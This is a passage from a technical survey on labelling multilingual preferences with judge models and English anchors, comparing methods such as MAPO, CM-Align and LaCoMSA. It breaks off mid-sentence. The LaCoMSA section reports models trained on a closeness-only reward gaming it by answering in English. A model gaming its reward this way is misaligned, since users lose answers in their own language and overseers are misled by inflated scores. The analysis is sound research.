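Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, compared a judge model's ratings of translated answers with its ratings of the originals. They described 144 situations in which a government restricts a right, translated them from English into seven other languages, and asked chatbots whether the action was acceptable. For the main results, they translated the answers back into English, and GPT-4.1 sorted them into five categories from "strongly reject" to "strongly endorse". To test this step, they had another model,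 Gemma 3 27B, judge both the translations and the originals using the same categories.

They compared the two sets of verdicts using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of verdicts in each category and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. Samway and colleagues report consistently low divergences for most combinations of language and chatbot. Zulu, the language with the fewest resources, was the exception. The verdicts on translated Zulu answers moved towards endorsing the restrictions, and more of them fell into the extreme categories. The researchers call the difference slight and suggest that translation lost information.

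However, a low divergence can accompany a substantial change. In this invented example, the verdicts shift in the same direction as those for Zulu:

| Verdict | Judged in the original | Judged in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly reject | 10% | 20% |
| Conditionally reject | 30% | 15% |
| Neutral | 20% | 10% |
| Conditionally endorse | 30% | 30% |
| Strongly endorse | 10% | 25% |

The share of extreme verdicts rises from 20% to 45%, yet the divergence is only about 0.07. The divergence also doesn't depend on which answer received which verdict. If half the answers are rejected and half endorsed, every verdict could switch and the divergence would still be 0. A preference label depends on how individual answers are judged, so low divergence is only weak evidence that translation would leave the labels unchanged.

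The task also suited translation, because whether an answer supports a policy depends on its content and not on its grammar or form of address. No one established which of the two Zulu verdicts was right, and Gemma may itself have misread the originals. In the main results, average scores in Zulu ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, the widest spread of any language. Judging the answers in translation could account for some of that spread.

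Samway and colleagues also checked the translated situations by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the originals. The table gives the similarity in meaning, as estimated by a language model, and the overlap in individual words (ROUGE-1). Both scores equal 1 for identical texts.

| Language | Average similarity in meaning | Lowest similarity in meaning | Average word overlap |
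|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.825 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Hindi | 0.938 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 | 0.750 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 | 0.578 |

Zulu again has the worst average, but the worst single result is in Russian. A language with a good average can therefore still have a translation that would spoil an individual label.

Translating back can also miss mistakes. One of the situations describes a hurricane that left much of a country "without power". The Chinese version uses 没有权力, which means "without authority", not "without electricity". Translating the phrase back into English would probably give "without power" again, hiding the error.

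### Faults that come from English

Some errors are especially hard to see in an English translation because they come from English. A French speaker who plays the cello says *Je joue du violoncelle*. A chatbot that follows English grammar too closely might write *Je joue le violoncelle*, which is wrong, but both sentences translate to "I play the cello".

In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,583 sentence pairs for a test called CALQUE, after the linguistic term for a word-for-word borrowing. In each pair, one sentence uses the phrasing native speakers prefer and the other uses phrasing carried over from another language. The pairs cover English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese, and describe body parts, everyday activities and the senses.

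The researchers measured which sentence 39 language models found more probable. Rare words and long sentences lower a probability whatever the grammar, so they corrected for both:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log p(S)-\log p_{\text{uni}}(S)}{|S|}.$$

Here $p(S)$ is the model's probability for the sentence, $p_{\text{uni}}(S)$ is the probability predicted from the frequencies of its individual tokens, and $|S|$ is its length. A model fails on a pair if it gives the borrowed phrasing the higher score. The table shows how often three of the larger models failed. In the English column, the borrowed phrasing comes from one of the other languages, and in the other columns it comes from English.

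| Model | English | French | Chinese | German | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base version | 5.1% | 18.7% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 43.0% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% | 36.2% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| Apertus 70B, base version | 7.5% | 16.1% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 49.9% | 61.0% |

In Portuguese, all three did worse than chance. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. In a separate comparison in Japanese, models had more trouble rejecting phrasings borrowed from English than those borrowed from five other languages, which suggests that English influences their judgments especially strongly.

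A literal translation can make the better sentence look worse. In Swedish, native speakers preferred *Axeln gick ur led på mig*, literally "The shoulder went out of joint on me", to *Jag dislokerade min axel*, "I dislocated my shoulder". All 28 models trained mainly on English scored the second sentence higher. An English reader given the literal translations would probably choose the second sentence too.

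CALQUE measures probabilities, so it doesn't show how often chatbots write sentences with borrowed phrasing or how judge models would label them. In most languages, a single native speaker did most of the annotation, and some of the borrowed phrasings are only slightly awkward. Still, the results also weaken the case for judging answers in the original language. A judge model that reads the French could notice *Je joue le violoncelle*, but it may not if it shares the chatbot's preference for English phrasing.

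### When translation may still be the better choice

The original text is only useful to a judge who can read it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that language models often have a poor command of languages with little training data. A judge that understands little of an answer in Zulu may learn more from a decent English translation than from the original.

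We can put this trade-off in numbers. Let $a_N$ be the judge's accuracy on the original answers, $q$ the share of pairs that translation makes identical, and $a_T$ its accuracy on the remaining pairs in translation. Translation gives more accurate labels if

$$(1-q)\,a_T+\frac q2>a_N.$$

Suppose translation makes 20% of pairs identical, so the judge gets half of those right by guessing, and it is right on 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 74%, so translation is better for a judge that would get fewer than 74% right in the original language. But overall accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes fall, and a developer who cares about formal address could still end up with worse labels for it.

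Recent comparisons mostly favour leaving the answer in its original language. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues' model got worse in every language but English when they translated the answers before scoring them. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* includes a prompt that tells the judge to translate a text into English before scoring it. With this prompt, the four judges' scores for machine translations in 11 African languages had correlations with human scores of between 0.244 and 0.331. With an English prompt and no translation step, the correlation was 0.075 to 0.132 higher for every judge. Translating first beat a prompt in the target language only for Aya, the judge that performed worst with target-language prompts.

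Translating first made scores more even across languages, but the scores agreed less with people's judgments. On translation and summarisation, the average score varied across languages by 10.3% of its mean (the coefficient of variation), compared with 12.2% for the English prompt without translation and 16.2% for the target-language prompt.

This was a hard test for translation because the human scores rated the quality of texts in African languages, and translating a text into English hides how fluent the original was. The judge also translated the texts itself, so a judge that couldn't read Yorùbá had to assess its own poor translation. However, its prompt still included the original, which made the test milder than judging from the translation alone. A specialised translation system might do better, but the study didn't test one.

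Translation also becomes less attractive as judge models learn more languages. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Gemini 3 Flash rated translations by reading them directly. Its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. The researchers cite 0.48 as a typical correlation between two human annotators on this kind of task. Khmer and Javanese are far from the best-resourced languages, so a developer shouldn't assume that a current judge needs English to read them. However, the judge could compare each translation with its source text, which makes the task easier than judging a chatbot's reply.

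None of these studies tests the case where translation could help most. In that case, a separate, competent system would translate two chatbot answers for a judge that barely reads their language, and the judge's choice would be compared with that of native speakers.

A developer can also keep the original alongside the translation. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the judge model translates the material into other languages, judges each version, and then reconsiders its verdict in light of the earlier verdicts and reasons. A simpler option is to compare content in English and check form in the original. For the Spanish shop, a program that searches for the words *tú*, *tu* and *te* would find three matches in reply B and none in reply A, so no judge would have to read Spanish.

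## Can closeness to an English answer replace a preference judgement?

Comparing the content of two answers in English still requires a judge, and several research groups have tried to avoid using one. In most of their methods, a model answers the same question in English and in the target language, and the target-language answer closest to the English one becomes the preferred answer. Other methods rank answers partly by the language they are in, or prefer translations of English answers.

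These methods assume that the English answer is right and that the best answer in any other language has the same meaning. This is reasonable for a question like the price of three parcels at €4 each, if the model multiplies correctly. But closeness to an English answer can't distinguish between the shop's two replies, just as an English reference couldn't.

### Scoring with a translation model

She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, wanted to improve mathematical reasoning outside English. Their model wrote several solutions to each problem in a language such as Swahili, and also solved it in English. A translation model, NLLB, then read each Swahili solution and calculated how probable the English solution would be as its translation:

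$$s(y^t)=P_{\text{NLLB}}(y^{en}\mid y^t).$$

In any pair of Swahili solutions, the researchers used the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer for DPO training. They repeated the process for three rounds.

One of their base models was MathOctopus 7B, a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics in ten languages. MAPO raised its average accuracy on the MSVAMP test from 41.2% to 57.4%, and its accuracy in Bengali from 27.7% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct solutions, which requires an answer key, raised the average to only 48.7%. On a second test, MGSM, MAPO raised the model's average only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and accuracy in English fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

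### Preferring translations from English

Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding (LIDR, 2024), the earlier method from Yang and colleagues' group, labels preferences without measuring closeness. For Spanish prompts, the model translates its own English answer into Spanish, and the method labels that translation as preferred and the answer the model wrote directly in Spanish as rejected. For English prompts, the original English answer is preferred to a translation into English.

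The label therefore depends only on how the model produced each answer. Suppose the model's direct reply to the Spanish shop uses *usted*, as the instruction requires, but its translated reply uses *tu pedido* for "your order". LIDR would then label the reply that breaks the instruction as preferred.

In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with random labels and with a method of their own. They sampled 30 answers per prompt in each language and chose as the reference the English answer that agreed most with the other English answers. For mathematics, this meant a majority vote on the final number. The target-language answer that agreed most with the reference became the preferred answer, and the one that agreed least became the rejected answer. The models trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian.

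The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A mathematics label counts as correct if the preferred answer has the right number and the rejected answer has a wrong one. The instruction-following column gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Source of labels | Correct mathematics labels | Mathematics, 10 languages | Code, 7 languages | Instruction following, 7 languages |
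|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 57.92% | 38.94% | 44.09% |
| Random | 12.78% | 56.76% | 32.29% | 46.88% |
| MAPO | 17.19% | 60.16% | 49.13% | 51.15% |
| LIDR | 17.47% | 54.52% | 42.42% | 42.65% |
| *CM-Align* | 78.85% | 61.20% | 53.31% | 55.26% |

Many pairs contained two right answers or two wrong ones, so the low figures in the first column don't mean that most labels were reversed. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a random pair has a correct label with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%. Random labels are reversed as often as they are correct, so about three-quarters of the random pairs must have been of this kind. *CM-Align* avoids many such pairs because it drops problems where all the answers agree. Still, MAPO's labels were barely better than random on this model. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B they were worse than random labels, at 6.69%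 compared with 13.94%.

LIDR did worst where the model translated badly. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's win rate for instruction following from 64.08% to 72.90% in English but lowered it from 27.71% to 6.98% in Spanish. MAPO improved all three models on all three tasks, though by less than *CM-Align*. Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran MAPO for one round of training instead of the three that She and colleagues used, so it might have done better with its original procedure.

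How closeness is measured also matters. When the researchers used a general measure of similarity in meaning instead of comparing final numbers, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.76% on mathematics, compared with 65.12% for the original method and 58.80% with no training. Two solutions that differ in a single digit can be almost identical under such a measure. Answers to ordinary instructions usually have no final number to compare, so *CM-Align* has to rely on this kind of similarity.

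### Rewarding agreement with an English anchor

A stronger model can also supply the English answer. Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, used references from Qwen3-235B, a model much larger than the ones they were training. The smaller model wrote its reasoning and a final answer in the target language, and earned the reward

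$$R=\big(\text{COMET}(a,a^{en})+\cos(r,r^{en})+\cos(T(r),r^{en})\big)\times f.$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $r$ the reasoning and $T(r)$ an English translation of the reasoning. COMET measures translation quality and was trained on human ratings, and $\cos$ measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The factor $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. Comparing the reasoning both directly and in translation limits the effect of an error in either comparison. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely, without recording preference pairs.

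The researchers trained on prompts in eight languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Korean, and averaged the results over four multilingual reasoning tests:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 72.8 |
| Imitating translated English answers | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a general multilingual reward model | 52.0 | 74.9 |
| Closeness to the English anchor | 59.6 | 80.2 |

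Imitating a translation helped much less than rewarding the model's own answers for agreeing with the English one. On MGSM, Llama scored 83.8% in English and averaged 82.0% in the other training languages, so the gap between them nearly disappeared. The models also improved in six languages that were not in the training data, including Bengali and Swahili.

### Measuring closeness inside the model

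The text most similar to an English answer may be another English answer, so a model rewarded for closeness can score highly by answering in English instead of the user's language. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, show how severe this problem can be and propose a correction.

They don't use an outside translation or similarity model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers. In the middle layers, answers to the same question tend to have similar representations whatever their language, while the last layers separate the languages more. Tran and colleagues compare each target-language answer $y$ with ten English answers at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, and average the similarities to get a closeness score $r$. They then use the final layer to check the language:

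$$\phi=\cos(y,c_t)-\cos(y,c_{en}),\qquad R=\sigma\big(0.5\,(\phi-r)\big)\times r.$$

The points $c_t$ and $c_{en}$ are the average representations of sentences in the target language and in English. If an answer is closer to English than to the target language, $\phi$ is negative and the final reward $R$ shrinks.

The next table applies the formula to the shop's replies and to an off-target answer, with invented values for $r$ and $\phi$.

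| | A (*usted*) | B (*tú*) | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the English answers, $r$ | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Language score, $\phi$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Weight, $\sigma(0.5(\phi-r))$ | 0.438 | 0.437 | 0.349 |
| Final reward, $R$ | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.331 |

The English answer would win easily on closeness alone. The weight puts both Spanish replies narrowly ahead of it, but if their closeness had been 0.70, they would have scored 0.315 and lost. B also beats A by a tiny margin that has nothing to do with the instruction.

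The correction made a large difference in practice. Tran and colleagues used the same tuned Llama 3 8B, training prompts and five languages as Yang and colleagues, so the table can include the earlier methods. Win rates are length-controlled averages on X-AlpacaEval.

| Method | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 2 | Answers in the right language after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.27% | – | 80.62% |
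| LIDR, best round | 13.91% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 16.52% | 18.24% | – |
| Closeness only | 12.51% | 6.37% | 20.47% |
| *LaCoMSA* | 18.76% | 19.08% | 90.78% |

After two rounds of training on closeness alone, fewer than 2% of the answers to Spanish, Russian, German or French prompts were in the right language. The average across languages, 20.47%, comes almost entirely from English. Meanwhile, the win rate in English rose from 17.24% to 25.96%, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen a clear improvement.

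Some judge models would also have missed the problem. On a conversation test where GPT-4o rated each answer separately, closeness alone raised the average score in Russian from 6.01 to 8.18 after one round, although only 30% of those answers were in Russian. *LaCoMSA* scored slightly lower, at 7.96, with 71% of its answers in Russian.

*LaCoMSA*'s lead over Yang and colleagues' method is less certain. After two rounds, it was behind in Russian (14.69% to 18.11%), and the two methods were nearly equal when the researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct (22.07% and 22.02%).

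### Ranking answers across languages

CRPO, the four-answer ranking by Lee and colleagues described earlier, doesn't measure closeness either. Its rank values, or gains $G$, are 9 for the good target-language answer, 7 for the good English one, 5 for the bad target-language one and 4 for the bad English one. If $s_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$, the ranking loss is

$$\sum_{G_i>G_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right),$$

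where $d$ is the number of places between the two answers in the model's current ranking. With only two answers and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The full method also trains the model to imitate the good target-language answer.

Lee and colleagues chose the gains so that quality would count for more than language. The good and bad target-language answers are 4 points apart, while the two good answers are 2 apart. But the term with $d$ gives more weight to pairs of answers that are adjacent in the ranking. When the model already has all four answers in the intended order, the quality comparison has a weight of 0.52 and the language comparison has a weight of 0.74.

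CRPO did better than DPO on the same data in all three better-resourced languages. The length-controlled win rates below have the same baseline and judge as the earlier ones for Swahili and Bengali.

| Model | Chinese, DPO | Chinese, CRPO | Indonesian, DPO | Indonesian, CRPO | Korean, DPO | Korean, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.80% | 64.18% | 57.92% | 63.83% | 54.28% | 63.02% |
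| Llama 3 8B | 60.24% | 62.45% | 59.24% | 67.97% | 64.97% | 68.45% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.65% | 62.83% | 55.98% | 66.81% | 51.49% | 62.90% |

The order of the two middle answers is debatable. A Spanish customer who reads no English would get more from a mediocre Spanish reply than from an excellent English one, but CRPO ranks the English one higher. Lee and colleagues tried the opposite order with Llama 3 8B. Win rates fell by about two points in Chinese, Korean and Indonesian and hardly changed in Bengali, but rose from 61.85% to 67.43% in Swahili. The researchers suggest that pushing the model harder towards the right language may help when it knows that language poorly.

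### Which language should the prompt be in?

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model to judge answers without comparing them with an English answer. The reward model was built on a multilingual base model, but its preference training was only in English. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote 64 answers per language, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. The rejected one was the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, a point the researchers chose to keep the contrast moderate.

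When they trained on seven languages together, some pairs contained answers in different languages, so they had to choose a language for the prompt. They tested three options on EuroLLM-9B. The figures are changes in the average score on EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and similar skills.

| Test language | Prompt in the preferred answer's language | Prompt in a random language | Prompt in the rejected answer's language |
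|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |

Matching the prompt's language to that of the preferred answer worked best in every language but Italian. This makes sense because pairing a Danish prompt with a preferred French answer and a rejected Danish one teaches the model to answer Danish prompts in French. The Italian average comes from only three datasets, and the researchers attribute the exception to variation among them.

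The gains on these tests were small even with matching prompts. EuroLLM-9B's open-ended answers beat those of its untrained version in 53.8–58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, when scored by one judge model, and in 51.1–56.9% when scored by another. A smaller model, Aya 3B, won more than half of comparisons in all seven languages with the first judge, but slightly less than half in Danish and English with the second. The study also tested finished models made with MAPO and with Yang and colleagues' method. These scored lower, but they had different base models, so the results don't show which method is better.

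### When the English answer is wrong or doesn't fit

An error in the English answer affects every language that uses it as an anchor. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in mathematics. A randomly chosen English solution from Llama 3.2 3B was correct 80.96% of the time, and the majority vote raised this to 90.84%. Across 4,500 training problems, that is roughly 860 wrong anchors for random choice and 410 for the vote, and each could cause wrong labels in four other languages. If the English solution gives 14 and the correct number is 12, a Chinese solution that reaches 12 may be labelled as the rejected response.

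| English reference | Correct references | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checked against the answer key | 100% | 65.84% |
| Chosen by majority vote | 90.84% | 65.12% |
| Chosen at random | 80.96% | 62.04% |
| No further training | – | 58.80% |

Wrong anchors in about one problem in five cut the gain from 7.0 points to 3.2. The vote recovered most of the loss, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of its English solutions. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, though Faisal and colleagues note that the expert's ability still limits how well their method can work.

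For mathematics, the assumption is reliable enough to be useful, and failures are easy to find with an answer key. Local advice is harder because the English anchor, like an English reference answer, may be right only in another country. Suppose a customer in Spain asks whether she can return a jacket she bought online. An English answer written with American shops in mind might say that it depends on the shop's policy, but in Spain she normally has 14 days to withdraw from the purchase, whatever the policy says. A closeness score would favour the Spanish answer that repeats the American rule. A majority vote among English answers wouldn't help if most of them also assumed an American shop.

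There is some evidence that an English anchor doesn't harm regional knowledge in general. On INCLUDE, which tests this knowledge in 44 languages, Faisal and colleagues' method raised Llama's score from 52.2% to 61.1% and Qwen's from 73.7% to 78.1%. But each question has a fixed correct answer, and the expert model may be able to state many of the relevant facts in English. The test doesn't show whether a model would mention the Spanish rule when a customer asks an open question.

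*CM-Align* also improved instruction following on OMGEval, a test adapted to different languages and checked by people. The published scores don't separate questions with local answers from the rest, so the gain could come mainly from questions whose answers are the same everywhere.

For style and culture, the papers offer mostly warnings. Tran and colleagues say that similarity inside the model may miss meanings that depend on culture or context. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not capture such differences and that biases in the English data could spread to other languages. Faisal and colleagues leave the English anchor's biases to future work. The open-ended results for *LaCoMSA*, CRPO and *CROCO* all come from judge models, not native speakers. A direct test would need native speakers to compare answers in cases where the English answer is unsuitable for their country,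 and would measure how often they reject the answer closest to the English one.

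## Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

Many of the win rates above come from judge models working in several languages. Comparing them across languages makes sense only if the judge would treat the same two answers alike in each one. To test this, researchers show a judge the same comparison in two languages and count how often its verdict changes. That share is the flip rate:

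$$\text{Flip}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[v_i^{en}\neq v_i^{t}\big].$$

Here $v_i^{en}$ and $v_i^{t}$ are the verdicts on pair $i$ in English and in the target language, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A change from "A is better" to a tie also counts as a flip.

### Flips and accuracy

In this invented example, a judge compares eight pairs of answers in English and in Spanish.

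| Pair | Correct label | Verdict in English | Verdict in Spanish | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | no |
| 2 | B | B | B | no |
| 3 | A | A | B | yes |
| 4 | B | A | B | yes |
| 5 | A | A | A | no |
| 6 | B | A | A | no |
| 7 | A | A | A | no |
| 8 | B | B | B | no |

The judge changes two of its eight verdicts between languages, a flip rate of 25%. Its accuracy is 75% in both because its verdict on pair 3 goes from right to wrong and its verdict on pair 4 goes from wrong to right. It is wrong about pair 6 in both languages, and the flip rate doesn't count that mistake.

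Let $b$ be the share of pairs that the judge gets right only in English, and $c$ the share it gets right only in the other language. Without ties, the flip rate is $b+c$ and the loss of accuracy is $b-c$.

### The same comparisons in English and Chinese

Yin's test, Judge-LS, measures flips on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. Of these, 319 are adversarial, meaning their designers tried to make the worse answer look good. GPT-4.1 Mini, instructed to preserve every mistake, rewrote each instruction and both answers in Chinese, and again in Chinese with some names and technical terms left in English. Four judge models then compared the answers in all three versions and in both orders, with the option of declaring a tie.

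| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixture | Flips, English to Chinese | Flips, English to mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

All four were most accurate in English. These figures give half credit for ties. Yin also reports accuracy with ties counted as wrong, and how often a verdict changed between right and wrong. From those two figures we can work out $b$ and $c$ for the Chinese version:

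| Judge | Right in both languages | Right only in English | Right only in Chinese | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.2% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.7% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 67.8% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

Roughly a third of the changes were improvements, so accuracy fell by much less than the flip rate. The two weaker judges were also wrong in both languages more often than they changed between right and wrong, and making them perfectly consistent across languages would not correct those errors.

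Easier comparisons are not always more stable. In English, the judges were less accurate on one adversarial subset than on the ordinary pairs (85.9% compared with 92.7%), but their verdicts on that subset flipped less often in Chinese (11.1% compared with 12.9%).

The instruction and the answers changed language together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the flips. Translation errors may also have caused some flips. No bilingual person checked the translations, although an automatic check flagged 19 items with large changes in length or in the numbers they contained. Without those items, the flip rates were 9.1–13.8%. A flip can also be correct, since *M-RewardBench* reports cases in which the better answer in English was no longer better in another language.

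### How much of this is due to language?

Judges also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to language. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers in English, 12.1% of verdicts changed on average, about as many as when the text went from English to Chinese (12.7%). Swapping the order changed 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixture. For Gemini, the figure rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixture. Many changes of both kinds probably involve pairs on which the judge has only a slight preference, so any small difference can alter the verdict.

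In Han and Kim's study of Korean support conversations, changing only the language of the rules and judging instructions altered 7.9–20.9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Rewording a Korean rule without changing its meaning altered 3.8–24.3% of verdicts on their short test conversations.

They also sent some requests three times without changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest flip rate between languages and was the most consistent across these repetitions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97). GPT-5.4 nano had the highest flip rate and was the least consistent (0.74). A judge's flip rate between languages thus partly reflects how unsteady it is in general. Yin set the judges' temperature to 0, which reduces random variation, but reports no repeated requests, so we can't tell how many of the flips would have happened without a change of language.

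A simple precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes some of the labels that depend on a slight preference, but it requires twice as many judgements.

### What a kappa of 0.3 means

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models across 25 languages. They used five datasets, each with the same material in several languages: questions about a passage, mathematics problems, translations, summaries and dialogue. The judges read one answer at a time and either marked it correct or incorrect, or scored it from 1 to 5. Treating each language as a separate rater, Fu and Liu reported the average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 mentioned earlier. The plain average of the results in their main table is lower, about 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for scores.

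A kappa of 0.3 means that the judge's verdicts disagreed 30% less than they would if it gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. It doesn't mean that the judge agreed with itself only 30% of the time. If a share $p$ of all verdicts is "correct", the chance that the judge gives different verdicts on the same answer in two languages is

$$D=2p(1-p)(1-\kappa).$$

With $\kappa=0.3$, verdicts in two languages differ 35% of the time if half the verdicts are "correct", but only about 4% of the time if 97% are. Fu and Liu's data often resemble the second case, because every answer they used was the dataset's own correct answer, which a good judge should almost always accept. The table applies the formula to the questions about a passage, which were available in 11 languages.

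| Judge | Verdicts of "correct" | Fleiss' kappa | Implied disagreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.7% | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 30.7% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa, yet its verdicts differed between languages more than twice as often as GPT-3.5's. Raw agreement can mislead too, because it can overstate consistency when one verdict dominates (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). A judge that called every answer correct would give the same verdict in every language and score 100% on Fu and Liu's test, which contains no wrong answers. It is best to report both measures and test judges on a balanced mix of good and bad answers.

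Fu and Liu found no clear benefit from larger models. On translations, for example, Qwen2.5 was more consistent at 14 billion parameters than at 72 billion. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, had no noticeable advantage either. These comparisons rely on kappa, so differences in how readily a model gives the verdict "correct" may have obscured a real effect.

Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the questions about a passage. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among three open models. When judging answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, far better than the worst of the three models (0.07) but below the best (0.36). Whether the votes come from one language or several may also matter. *When Languages Disagree* found that repeated votes in one language changed little, while combining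 a judge's verdicts from several languages made it more consistent and more accurate.

Voting doesn't necessarily make judges agree more with people, though. When Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human labels, a majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, while the best single judge had 49.4.

### Newer judges on balanced answers

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) corrected the imbalance in a follow-up, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* Using 311 exam questions in 23 languages, they showed every judge the right answer and a wrong one separately and asked whether each was correct. Jev is a model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts and writes no text.

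| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa across 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

GPT-6.1 had a flip rate of 2.2%, so a kappa of 0.3 no longer describes the best judges, at least on questions with a fixed answer. Some languages were weaker than the averages suggest, such as Yorùbá, where Jev matched its English verdicts only 77.5% of the time. When the judges abandoned a correct English verdict in another language, Jev more often accepted a wrong answer, while Qwen more often rejected a right one.

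Stability on exam questions doesn't guarantee good preference labels. Liu and colleagues also tested the judges on 5,166 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, with labels based on human ratings. GPT-6.1 matched the label on 72.0% of these pairs, slightly behind Jev (74.6%) and Qwen (74.7%). The researchers report no flip rate between languages for these pairs, so it isn't known how stable current judges are on ordinary preferences.

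### Do judges prefer answers in English?

In the studies above, the judge never had to choose between answers in different languages. Yin tested such a choice by pairing the better English answer from each item with its Chinese translation. The two should be equally good, so the expected verdict is a tie.

| Judge | Tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
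| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

When the judges did choose, they chose Chinese more often than English. DeepSeek chose Chinese about 15 times and English 6 times, which is too few verdicts to show a real preference. Claude's preference for Chinese is much clearer.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, came to a different conclusion. They used exam questions in English and 14 other languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Swahili and Yorùbá. The judge saw a right answer and a wrong one, one of them in English and the other in the target language, and had to choose. The prompt told it to disregard the language of the answers. The researchers measured the preference for English as

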